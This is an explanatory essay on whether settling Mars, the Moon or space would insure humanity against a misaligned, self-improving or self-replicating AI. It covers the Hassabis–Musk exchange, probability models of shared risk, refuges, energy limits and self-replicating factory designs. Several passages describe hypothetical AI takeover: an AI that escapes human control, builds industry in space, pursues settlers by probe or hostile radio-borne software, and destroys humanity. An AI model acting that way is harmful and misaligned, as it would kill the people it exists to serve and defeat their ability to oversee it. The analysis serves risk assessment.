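# Would space settlement protect humanity from a self-replicating or self-improving AI?

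## The insurance argument for settling space and the reply that AI would follow

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth. Advocates have long defended it as insurance, since a disaster that ruins one world would spare people living on others. The best-known advocate of this argument is Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX. Critics reply that an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could also build spacecraft, grow by using the resources of other worlds and reach the settlements, so distance would only delay the danger. This reply is usually attributed to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who reportedly made it to Musk over lunch.

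### The case for a second home

In the 1950s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke warned that humanity, confined to Earth, had "too many eggs in one rather fragile basket". The physicist Stephen Hawking later argued, in The Economist's paraphrase, that people on a single planet are sitting ducks for a supervirus, a malevolent AI or a nuclear war. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, quotes both remarks from a sceptical Economist leader and disputes that leader. In 2014 Elon Musk held that securing humanity's future would take a million people on Mars, as summarised in *Elon Musk talks about a life on Mars* (van der Berg, 2014). In a conversation with the financier Larry Fink, transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk gave as his underlying reason that nobody knows of life anywhere else, so people should treat consciousness as "precarious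 and delicate".

As insurance, space settlement protects the species but does little for the individual settler. Musk has scoffed at the idea of Mars as an escape hatch for the rich. CleanTechnica's *Elon Axios Interview* (2018) quotes him as saying, "Your probability of dying on Mars is much higher than earth." He also compared an honest advertisement for the trip to Ernest Shackleton's for the Antarctic.

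Space settlement is meant to insure against existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of what humanity could become. Practical Ethics bases the case for settlement less on the odds of extinction than on the fact that extinction, unlike even the worst massacre, would also prevent every later generation from existing. The post argues that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans are unusually numerous, widespread and adaptable, so their risk of natural extinction should be not much above one in a million per year, or about one in ten thousand per century. It rates human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, far higher. Most of the value of a second home must therefore come from protection against human-made dangers, including AI.

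The Economist's leader also challenged the insurance argument, saying that wars and diseases might kill billions of people but would not kill everyone. If that is right, AI is the only item on Hawking's list that could cause human extinction, and the leader said a malevolent AI would be unlikely to leave a second world alone. Practical Ethics concedes the point about AI but replies that a catastrophe short of extinction could still wreck civilisation and leave the survivors far more exposed to whatever came next.

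### What Hassabis said to Musk

Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012 and later talked in the canteen of the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles. The earliest report of that conversation appears to be Maureen Dowd's, in Vanity Fair in March 2017. In her telling, Musk called interplanetary colonisation the most important project in the world, and Hassabis said the same of artificial superintelligence. Musk countered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, so that people would have a refuge if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis was amused and replied, in Dowd's paraphrase, that AI "would simply follow humans to Mars".

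Two accounts from 2023 differ on whether Hassabis warned Musk that AI could follow people to Mars. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Musk describes Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replies that the plan will work so long as superintelligent machines do not follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk, who has never considered this, is speechless. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023), Musk lists the dangers of world war, asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis tells him to add AI, but neither man mentions it following people to Mars. Musk falls silent for almost a minute and soon afterwards invests $5 million in DeepMind.

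The two later accounts agree that Hassabis introduced the subject, and Musk's subsequent investment is consistent with the idea being new to him. Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly on the visit, so that version may rely on Hassabis's memory. How the reply was worded matters more than who gets credit for it. "AI would simply follow" is a prediction, while "the plan works so long as AI does not follow" is a condition that leaves open whether an AI could or would follow.

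Musk had made the point in public before any of these reports. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014), at a Vanity Fair event on 8 October 2014 he thought an apocalypse, if one came, would probably "follow people from Earth". Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, took this to mean that Mars would be a poor escape from dangerous technology. Musk has not held that view consistently. Dowd's article notes that he sees scenarios in which AI would not follow, but does not say what they are. By 2023, with AI advancing quickly, he was telling Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

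### Mars, the Moon and AI since 2025

Early in 2025, The Space Review wrote that Musk seemed to be steering American space policy away from the Moon and towards Mars. But on 8 February 2026, he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. In the post, which Universe Magazine reproduced, he estimated that such a city might take less than ten years and one on Mars more than twenty. He said the company's mission was still to "extend consciousness and life as we know it to the stars", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*.

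In July, Musk told The Economist that AI will exceed human intelligence within five years and that humans will no longer be in charge of the world within ten, according to Novak (2026) in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*. On Musk's own figures, then, humans lose control around 2036 and the Martian city arrives in the second half of the 2040s at the earliest, about ten years late as insurance against AI. Musk does not describe the loss of control as a catastrophe, however, and promised an age of abundance in the same interview.

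SpaceX has become an AI company by merging with Musk's AI firm, xAI. Fortune (2026) describes its plans for data centres in space, an idea that Google is also pursuing with solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. *SpaceX的终极赌注* (NASA爱好者, 2026), an article by a Chinese space enthusiast, says that Musk's pay depends on two goals. The first is a company valuation of $7.5 trillion together with a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. The second is data centres in space that draw at least 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's current rate of total energy use. *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that Musk predicted in September that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow until it met natural limits.

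If the refuge needs self-expanding industry, and the company that builds it also puts its computers in orbit, a dangerous AI pursuing the settlers from Earth might find much of what it needs already in space. It also might not have to travel by rocket, because software can reach Mars by radio in minutes and run on computers the settlers have brought.

Musk returned to the theme in an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Mironov, 2026) reports that he proposed archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and named natural disaster, world war and loss of control over AI as the threats. According to the headline of Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), Musk puts the chance that runaway AI destroys humanity above zero. An archive is a more modest policy than a colony, but it could shorten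 the centuries of technological regress that Musk fears after a collapse, if somebody survives to read it.

### Self-improvement and self-replication

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. At the 2014 event, Musk gave the example of a spam filter that is told to get rid of junk e-mail and determines that the best method is to get rid of humans. The harm comes from a badly specified goal and, in the story, enough ability to carry it out, rather than from malice.

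According to Musk, the ability came from "recursive self-improvement". An AI improves itself when it does AI research that raises its own abilities or those of its successors. This differs from self-replication, in which a system makes working copies of all of itself, including the machinery that makes the copies, from raw materials. A program that rewrote its own code might become ten times better at chemistry, but it would still run on the same chips, draw the same current and have no new mines or power stations. A self-replicating factory on the Moon would dig up soil, refine it and assemble a second factory that could do the same. If every factory built another in each round, there would be 1,024 after ten rounds. The factories wouldn't need to be intelligent, since even bacteria replicate without thinking. A program that copies itself onto other people's computers is not self-replicating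 in this sense, because somebody else had to make the computers.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and carries out a growing share of their research. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading developers believed their technology had reached the singularity, which it defines as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Hassabis had spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". AI does not yet do all of the research, and forecasts of when it will vary widely. Self-replication is much less advanced, since no factory yet builds a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

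The reply to the insurance argument relies on the AI having both intelligence and its own industry. An intelligent AI without industry would depend on human power stations, which might not outlast the humans. If it had industry but lacked intelligence, it could spread across the solar system and still fail against settlers who studied it and adapted.

### The reply as five premises

Set out in full, the claim that AI would follow rests on five premises.

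1. Settlement protects only against dangers that strike places independently.
2. A capable AI could build industry beyond Earth and cross space.
3. It would have reason to do so.
4. Settlers could neither outrun it nor pass out of its reach.
5. They could not hold it off.

The first premise applies to insurance in general. Owning two houses on the same flood plain, for example, gives little protection against floods. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay by a doctoral student, similarly separates dangers that stay on one planet from those that can spread. Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts stay on one planet, so settlers elsewhere escape them. Self-replicating machines and superintelligent AI can spread, and the essay lists them among the few things that might end a civilisation spanning a whole galaxy. A danger that can destroy several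 settlements together is a common-cause risk, and the remaining four premises are meant to show that AI is one.

The second and third premises are separate because an AI able to follow settlers into space might have no motive to do so. A spam filter whose goal was to eliminate every source of junk mail would have a reason to go to Mars once settlers there had e-mail. An AI whose goal concerned only one building or country might have no such reason, although it could still go to gain resources or reduce the number of its rivals. If, as Musk believes, there are scenarios in which AI would not follow, they may be ones in which it has no motive to.

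The fourth premise contains two claims of very different scale. The first is about a race between ships, in which settlers may have a head start but the AI pursuing them may be faster. The second is about the expansion of the universe, which carries remote galaxies away so quickly that nothing leaving here now can ever reach them. Settlers who got far enough away might in principle be out of an AI's reach for the same reason.

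The essay supports the fifth with the example of nuclear weapons, which could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. Its author expects destruction to outstrip defence at the limits of technology, and guesses that a superintelligent AI, if created, would have an 80 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation, and self-replicating machines a 75 per cent chance. These are personal estimates with no calculation behind them, and the author concedes that war has typically favoured the defender.

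The reply requires premises two to five all to be true, so the settlers need only one of them to be false. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would be true about 66 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, that falls to about 41 per cent. The later probabilities depend on how strongly the earlier premises hold. An AI that had already turned the asteroids into factories would be harder to outrun and harder to fight, so someone who grants the second premise in its strongest form has reason to assign higher probabilities to the later ones.

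Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that settlement offers no permanent safety from such an AI. People who repeat the Hassabis anecdote often treat the argument as showing that settlement offers no benefit at all. Practical Ethics accepts that some dangers would threaten both worlds but still defends settlement. A second world would guard against disasters that stay on one planet, and the post argues that this reduction in risk is valuable by itself. Against the shared dangers, dispersion would improve the chances of survival and give people time to respond. How useful that time would be depends on how long it lasts and whether the settlers could do anything with it.

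## When a second home lowers the risk of extinction

Basic probability shows how far the first premise holds, that settlement protects only against dangers that strike places independently. Suppose humanity has N settlements, including Earth, and each has the same probability p of perishing within a century. If their fates are independent, meaning that losing one does not change the odds for the rest, the chance of losing all of them is p^N. If p is 10 per cent, having two settlements reduces the chance of extinction to 1 per cent, and having three reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

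Now add a common-cause danger that has probability c of striking during the century and kills everyone everywhere if it does. Humanity can then die out in two ways. Either the common danger strikes, or it does not (which has probability 1 − c) and every settlement perishes separately. Adding the two gives

P(all lost) = c + (1 − c)p^N

Adding settlements brings p^N closer to zero but doesn't change the first term, so the total never falls below c. The figures below assume that p is 10 per cent and c is 5 per cent.

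| Number of homes | Extinction risk with no common danger | Extinction risk with c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The second home removes more than half of the total risk. The third removes less than one percentage point, and all later homes together remove less than a tenth of a point. With two homes, halving c would lower the total from 5.95 to about 3.5 per cent, a larger reduction than any number of extra homes could achieve.

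Few real dangers are either wholly local or wholly shared. Let p be the probability that a disaster destroys Earth, and s the probability that it also destroys the second home if it has destroyed Earth. The chance of losing both is p × s. If s is one half, a second home halves the risk of extinction from that danger. The first premise is therefore too strong, because settlement gives some protection against any danger that is not certain to spread, and the protection is greater when s is smaller.

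### Which dangers two worlds would share

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are the risks least likely to strike both planets. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, thinks it exceedingly unlikely that such events would hit two planets in quick succession. A second home would therefore protect against them almost completely, though the philosopher Ian Stoner finds it hard to imagine an impact that would kill every human even on one planet, since people, unlike the dinosaurs, could keep themselves warm. A nearby supernova would strike Earth and Mars together, and only people around other stars would escape.

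Nuclear war is mostly local, though Stoner objects that people carry the danger of war with them wherever they go. Joseph Gottlieb replied in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that a war on Earth need not break out on Mars too. Whether it did would depend on politics. Matthew Rendall points out in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. A Martian city would be an obvious target if it belonged to one of the warring powers, but nobody would have much reason to attack an independent city with little trade.

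How much protection Mars offers against engineered pandemics depends on whether accidents or attackers account for most of the risk. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory by accident, aircraft would carry it around the Earth within days, but the voyage to Mars takes months. The Mariner 7 probe took 128 days in 1969, long enough for most infections to become apparent before a ship landed. Thorstad doubts, however, that attackers who could infect and kill everyone on Earth would fail to get their pathogen to another planet.

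Existential risk also includes people surviving under a permanent tyranny. Distance affects whether such a tyranny could hold together. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites a study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires which suggests that a government can hold together only if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. Mars is well within those limits, but a colony at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.2 light-years, would be far outside them. Martians could also produce a tyranny of their own, because whoever controlled the air supply would have power over everyone who depended on it.

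Misaligned AI is at the far end of the scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, but that a few dangers are "almost completely correlated". His two examples are misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, which is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Ord concludes that settlement would help secure humanity's future but would not be enough on its own. Gottlieb accepts AI as a plausible exception to the case for settlement and, following Ord, says that settlement's benefit is to remove the uncorrelated part of the total risk.

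Any such list is incomplete. As Practical Ethics notes, nuclear weapons, designer pathogens and gene drives (genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population) did not exist a century ago, and the coming centuries will probably add more. A telescope that searches for asteroids helps only against asteroids, while a second home might save humanity from a danger nobody has yet thought of, provided that danger did not spread.

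### Settlements that depend on Earth

A disaster confined to Earth can also kill a settlement that depends on Earth for supplies. If settlers on Mars could not make their own computer chips, medicines and airlock seals, a supervolcano that wiped out humanity on Earth would kill the settlers too, but more slowly, as their last shipment wore out.

Let d be the probability that the second home dies from lack of supplies after Earth is lost. In the worked case, two fully independent homes gave a total risk of 5.95 per cent. If d is one half, the total rises to about 10.2 per cent. If d is one, it returns to 14.5 per cent, the same as for a single home, so in this calculation even a colony of a million people would not lower the risk if it could not survive without Earth's supplies.

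A self-sufficient colony would be hard to establish. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a colony would need about 5,000 people to sustain its population long term, and notes that nobody knows whether humans can reproduce reliably in Martian gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's. If they can't, Gottlieb suggests, settlers could build spinning stations in orbit where women could spend their pregnancies in full gravity. Gottlieb also uses an estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. One reader of the Practical Ethics essay proposed Antarctica as a test. Antarctica has breathable air and abundant water, but no settlement there is self-sufficient.

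A partly self-sufficient colony could still help. In the discussion after Rendall's essay, one reader argued that a colony need only outlast the disaster and then return to Earth. With ten years of spare parts, settlers on Mars could wait out a nuclear winter or a pandemic that lasted five, then resettle Earth, which would still be far more habitable than Mars. This plan depends on the disaster ending, so it would not work if an AI had killed everyone on Earth and remained there.

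### How many homes permanent survival would take

The calculations so far cover one century, but a constant risk accumulates over longer periods. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that if the chance of surviving each year is constant and below one, the chance of surviving forever is zero. A civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if it keeps improving its yearly odds.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out whether anything that can be copied and restored could survive forever. Their mathematics also applies to settlements. They assumed that each copy has a probability µ of being lost in a given period, that losses are independent, and that survivors replace lost copies faster than new losses occur. If there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance that at least one survives the period is 1 − µ^N(t), and the chance of surviving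 forever is the product of these terms over all periods. The product is zero for any fixed number of copies, but it stays above zero if the sum of µ^N(t) over all periods is finite.

That requires very little growth. It is enough for N(t) to grow as log_a t, where a lies between 1 and 1/µ. Since µ^(log_a t) equals t^(log_a µ), each term of the sum is a power of t. Such a sum is finite when the exponent is less than −1, which is the case here because a is less than 1/µ.

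Suppose µ is 10 per cent and humanity begins with one home, adding another each time the number of elapsed periods multiplies by five. It would have nine homes after a million periods and thirteen after a billion, and its chance of surviving forever would be about 44 per cent. If it added a home only each time the number of elapsed periods multiplied by ten, which is 1/µ, the chance would be zero.

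It does little harm if some of the copies share the same fate. If half of ten settlements always survived or perished together, the ten would be as good as six independent ones, and logarithmic growth in their number would still be enough. A danger to all the copies at once is much more serious. Sandberg and Armstrong note that indefinite survival is impossible, however many copies there are, unless this common danger falls towards zero over time. A common danger of 5 per cent per century leaves at most a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty centuries and a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. They expect common dangers to dominate in practice, and once they do, adding copies brings no advantage. Some of these dangers could come from the backup system itself. For example, a fault in detecting lost copies could leave nobody aware that one needed replacing.

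A few truly independent worlds would protect humanity from extinction by asteroids or volcanoes almost indefinitely, but even settling the whole galaxy would not protect it from a misaligned AI that could reach every world.

### Would settlement end the period of high risk?

Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, but it will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to become spacefaring to survive. Thorstad disputes that space settlement would end the time of perils.

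His argument begins with a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected number of centuries still to come is (1 − r)/r. That is four at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. The worked case fits this model if survivors re-establish any lost home by the start of the next century. With one home, and a risk of 14.5 per cent, humanity can expect about 5.9 more centuries. A second home nearly triples that to about 15.8, but an unlimited number of homes would raise it only to 19, because the common danger would remain.

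Thorstad disputes the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which he thinks holds only if the risk soon becomes tiny. In one calculation, the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, and this century's risk is cut by a tenth. If the risk stays high for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. It is worth only 2.8 centuries if the high risk lasts ten centuries, and 1.6 if it lasts two but then drops only to 1 per cent. For settlement to support the belief, it would have to lower the risk a great deal and quickly.

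Thorstad finds no prospect in Ord's own figures that settlement would substantially lower the risk. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, natural risk at one in ten thousand and climate change at one in a thousand. If settlement removed the natural and climate risks completely, the total would fall from about 16.7 to 16.6 per cent. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten, which is more than half of the total. He considers that risk almost completely shared between Earth and a settlement.

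That calculation shows very little benefit from settlement because it treats every other human-made danger as fully shared. Suppose instead that AI is the only shared danger and that everything else, including engineered pandemics, strikes each world independently. The formula then gives a risk of about 10.5 per cent for two equally secure homes. On Ord's numbers, a second home therefore lowers the risk by between a tenth of a percentage point and about six points, depending largely on how far pandemics and unforeseen dangers are shared. Ord's figures are rough, and the one with the best evidence, for asteroids, adds very little to the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether he implies more precision than the evidence allows, and notes that some of the true risks could be orders of magnitude lower.

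Thorstad grants that a civilisation spread over many light-years might have years of warning before a catastrophe travelled from one star to the next. But he expects such a civilisation to be many millennia away, too late to shorten the time of perils. In the nearer future, he finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligent machine could control all life on Earth and then lose to a few colonists on Mars.

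Rendall replies that not every settlement would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact with everyone else. A hostile program sent by radio does nothing unless somebody receives and runs it, so a colony that refused to listen might escape. Others might use AI to police their communications, or give up modern technology altogether. If there were enough settlements, a surviving minority could still have a very long future. Rendall also points out that Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by helping humanity manage its other risks.

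Readers of Rendall's essay raised two good objections. First, an AI that wanted to kill the settlers could send a probe even if they never switched on a radio. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Second, people can give up technology only where they can live without it. A village that returned to the Stone Age on Earth might last for thousands of years, but settlers on Mars would need technology to supply their air.

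Having many hidden colonies would probably help less than Rendall's appeal to numbers suggests. If each of ten colonies had an independent one-in-ten chance of escaping a misaligned AI, the probability that at least one escaped would be about 65 per cent. But the chances would probably not be independent, because an AI that had learned to find one colony would be better at finding the next. Rendall's reply is more persuasive against dangers that spread by imitation or persuasion, such as a harmful ideology, than against an AI that plans a pursuit.

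### Mars compared with refuges on Earth

Gottlieb defends settling Mars even though a colony might not save humanity from extinction. The 2019 article answers Stoner, who argued that people ought not to settle Mars because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb imagines a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer, which nobody can extract without destroying the building. Gottlieb thinks most people would try to extract it even with only a 30 per cent chance of success, which is also the article's conservative estimate for a Mars colony. Since the survival of the species matters more than a cure for cancer, the case for Mars should be stronger still. Gottlieb does not claim that people have a duty to settle the planet. Establishing such a duty would require a full comparison with other ways to reduce the risk.

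The formula supports part of this reasoning. Even a Mars colony with a 70 per cent chance of failing before it was needed would lower the risk in the worked case from 14.5 to about 11.7 per cent. But the pyramid analogy leaves out the alternatives, because the imagined doctors have no other promising treatment, while people who fear extinction could build refuges on Earth.

Anders Sandberg, who also worked on backup copies, writes in a Practical Ethics essay that such refuges would cost little compared with settling Mars. Their occupants would have gravity, water and air, and could rejoin the outside world by walking out. One of Sandberg's readers argued that even after a nuclear war and a massive pandemic, Earth would seem like paradise compared with Mars. A bunker whose occupants could survive half of the disasters that killed everyone on the surface would lower the risk in the worked case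 to about 9.8 per cent. That is a lower risk than with the unreliable Mars colony, and the bunker would probably be far cheaper.

Mars offers isolation in return. Travellers spend months effectively in quarantine, communication delays make it harder for dangerous information to spread, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. Sandberg thinks a base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages, and that settlements among the asteroids would add dispersion and the ability to move. Gottlieb notes that other researchers have questioned how well refuges on Earth would work, and that an underground complex stocked for thousands of years would also be a formidable project. Asteroid defence protects against only one danger and may itself be dangerous. Thorstad reports that leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because military or mining interests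 could use the same methods to send one towards Earth.

The choice also depends on where the money comes from. If there is one fixed budget for reducing existential risk, settling Mars would take money from vaccines, arms control and AI safety, and Gottlieb concedes that it may be too expensive for what it adds. Launch costs are falling, though. The Space Shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram carried, while SpaceX's target for its Starship rocket is $10. Ord suggests that space settlement might inspire people to give money that would never have gone to bunkers, and might even enlarge the total budget for safety. Sealed habitats that recycle their own air and food would also make excellent refuges on Earth. Sandberg concludes that space refuges "are not crazy" but may not be the best use of the money.

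In the worked case, the second home lowers the risk of extinction by 8.55 percentage points, even if nobody ever finds a way to reduce c. This illustrates Sandberg's point that protection against one-world disasters is valuable by itself. Gottlieb adds that settlers could turn Martian ice into rocket fuel and use Mars as a staging post for more distant colonies, which would share fewer of Earth's dangers.

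## Whether machines could outgrow the Earth

To pursue people through space, an AI would need an industry able to build and launch ships. The second premise in the reply to the insurance argument assumes it could have one. Physics limits how large such an industry could grow on Earth, and the limit around the Sun is far higher. How quickly machines could expand from the first limit to the second is much less certain.

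### Energy, heat and raw materials

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts humanity's current energy use at about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 W, about 8,500 times as much. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 W, so the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of its output.

Much of the sunlight that reaches the Earth is impractical to collect. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of it, and most of the rest falls on the sea. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, presents a theoretical design for a very light solar power system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). He estimates that covering all the land on Earth with it would yield about 6 × 10^15 W, or 300 times present energy use. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the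 effects of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate of about 3,000 times in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* It thinks that collecting sunlight throughout the solar system could multiply the total by another billion.

Heat limits how much power machines can use on Earth from any source other than sunlight on the ground. All the energy they use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat, as DSHR's Blog (2026) explains in a post on work by Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this ceiling the Kelvin Limit. Power beamed down from orbit would also add new heat.

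The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 W of sunlight. Adding 1 per cent to that heat would take 60 times humanity's present energy use. Because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the temperature at which the planet radiates would rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or roughly 0.6 °C, before melting ice and extra water vapour amplified the warming. If fusion plants released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by nearly 50 °C.

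This ceiling protects people more than machines, because electronics can run at temperatures that would kill everyone. An AI indifferent to human survival could exceed it for a while but would not gain much. Even if the planet's absolute temperature doubled, it would shed only sixteen times as much heat, enough for four more doublings of energy use.

Raw materials would run short later than one might expect. Building Binder's solar design would exhaust present reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts and of tin at about 1,000, while copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could do without caesium. Oil would run short much sooner. Binder (2026) calculates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that building enough factories and machines for an economy four times the present size would use up most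 of the remaining oil reserves.

### From the Earth's sunlight to the Sun's output

The number of doublings n that separates present energy use from any larger figure is

n = log2(larger figure ÷ present use)

For the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the ratio is 8,500 and n is about 13. For the Sun's whole output, the ratio is 1.9 × 10^13 and n is about 44. The number of years is n times the doubling time. The table counts from the end of 2026. It includes two growth rates from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), in which Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 per cent a year.

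| Growth in energy use | Equals the Earth's sunlight | Equals the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2040 | 2071 |
| 15% a year (doubles in 5 years) | 2092 | 2246 |
| Doubles every ten years | 2157 | 2468 |
| 3% a year (doubles in 23 years) | 2333 | 3061 |

These dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the size of the resource. If the estimate of present energy use were wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings needed would change by only 3.3. Such growth also gives little warning. An industry that doubled every year would go from using 1 per cent of the Earth's sunlight to all of it in less than seven years.

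The table assumes the doubling time stays the same when industry leaves the Earth. That is a large assumption, because the last 31 of the 44 doublings would have to happen in space, where there is no industry today.

### How a factory could copy itself

In a self-replicating factory on the Moon, a refinery would separate excavated soil into iron, aluminium, silicon, oxygen and other materials. Workshops would turn these into parts such as beams, cables, motors and solar cells, and robots would assemble the parts into new diggers, furnaces and workshops. A control system would schedule the work, check the results and order repairs. The last step would be to load a copy of the factory's instructions into the new machines.

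The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-replicating machine in the late 1940s. His design uses a single set of instructions in two ways. A constructor follows the instructions to build the new machine, and a copier then duplicates them without interpreting them and puts the duplicate inside. The instructions therefore don't need to contain a plan of themselves, which would require a plan within that plan, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. Von Neumann's proof shows that self-replication involves no contradiction, but it doesn't cover how a machine would get parts such as ball bearings.

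In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a self-replicating lunar factory. A seed of about 100 tonnes of machinery would land on the Moon, run on sunlight and build a copy of itself in about a year. The designers expected the Earth to keep supplying a small share of the parts, such as electronics, that were too difficult to make on the Moon. NASA never built the factory. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) mention the design as one that later generations should be able to surpass.

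A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make without outside supplies. If closure is less than complete, the imports needed double each time the number of factories doubles. A 100-tonne factory with 99 per cent closure needs one tonne from Earth to make its first copy. After twenty doublings there are about a million factories, and the next doubling needs about a million tonnes from Earth.

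The most detailed design based on current technology falls well short of full self-replication. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft weighing less than 100 kilograms that would mine an asteroid and use 3D printers to reproduce about 70 per cent of its mass. It would carry microchips and other small electronics for its copies. Printers that make structural parts from metal can weigh less than 20 kilograms, but those that make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms and are very hard for a small probe to copy. Borgue and Hein conclude that partial self-replication would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

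Measuring closure by mass also makes it look easier to achieve than it is. Chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99 per cent of its own mass but not the chips that control it.

Borgue and Hein also doubted that the AI of 2020 could manage large-scale mining and manufacturing without human help. There is less reason for that doubt now that AI systems can do longer and more complicated work. However, the robots that already assemble copies of themselves use ready-made parts, so they automate only the last stage of replication.

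### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm is a large collection of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how quickly automated machinery could build one from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

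They assume that the work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power. A tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost. They also assume that turning the material into collectors and moving them into position takes five years, and that half of the planet is suitable for making them.

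Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels produce about 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts are used to launch material. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machinery can launch 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. A year's material makes about 270 square kilometres of new collectors. Five years later these begin to send power back to Mercury, and each square kilometre supplies enough to add another 270 a year.

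Under these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Pulling the planet apart takes only as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes, so energy would not be the obstacle. A simplified version of the calculation, which treats Mercury's gravity as constant, shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

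| Change to the assumptions | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Starting panels 100 times smaller | 36 |
| Half as much usable power from sunlight | 36 |
| A tenth as much energy for lifting | 50 |
| Processing takes 10 years instead of 5 | 56 |
| Processing takes 50 years | 220 |
| Processing takes 1 year | 9 |

The processing delay matters most. Cutting the energy available for lifting to a tenth adds less than 20 years, while making the delay ten times longer adds almost 190 years. Exponential growth soon makes up for a small start or a wasteful process, but the delay recurs with every generation of collectors, since each depends on the one before.

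The five-year figure also excludes the time needed to build the plants that turn rock into collectors. Their capacity would have to grow from a million tonnes a year to more than 10^20. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes 55 doublings. If the plants could double only once a year, the project would take at least 55 years, and if they doubled every ten years, it would take 550.

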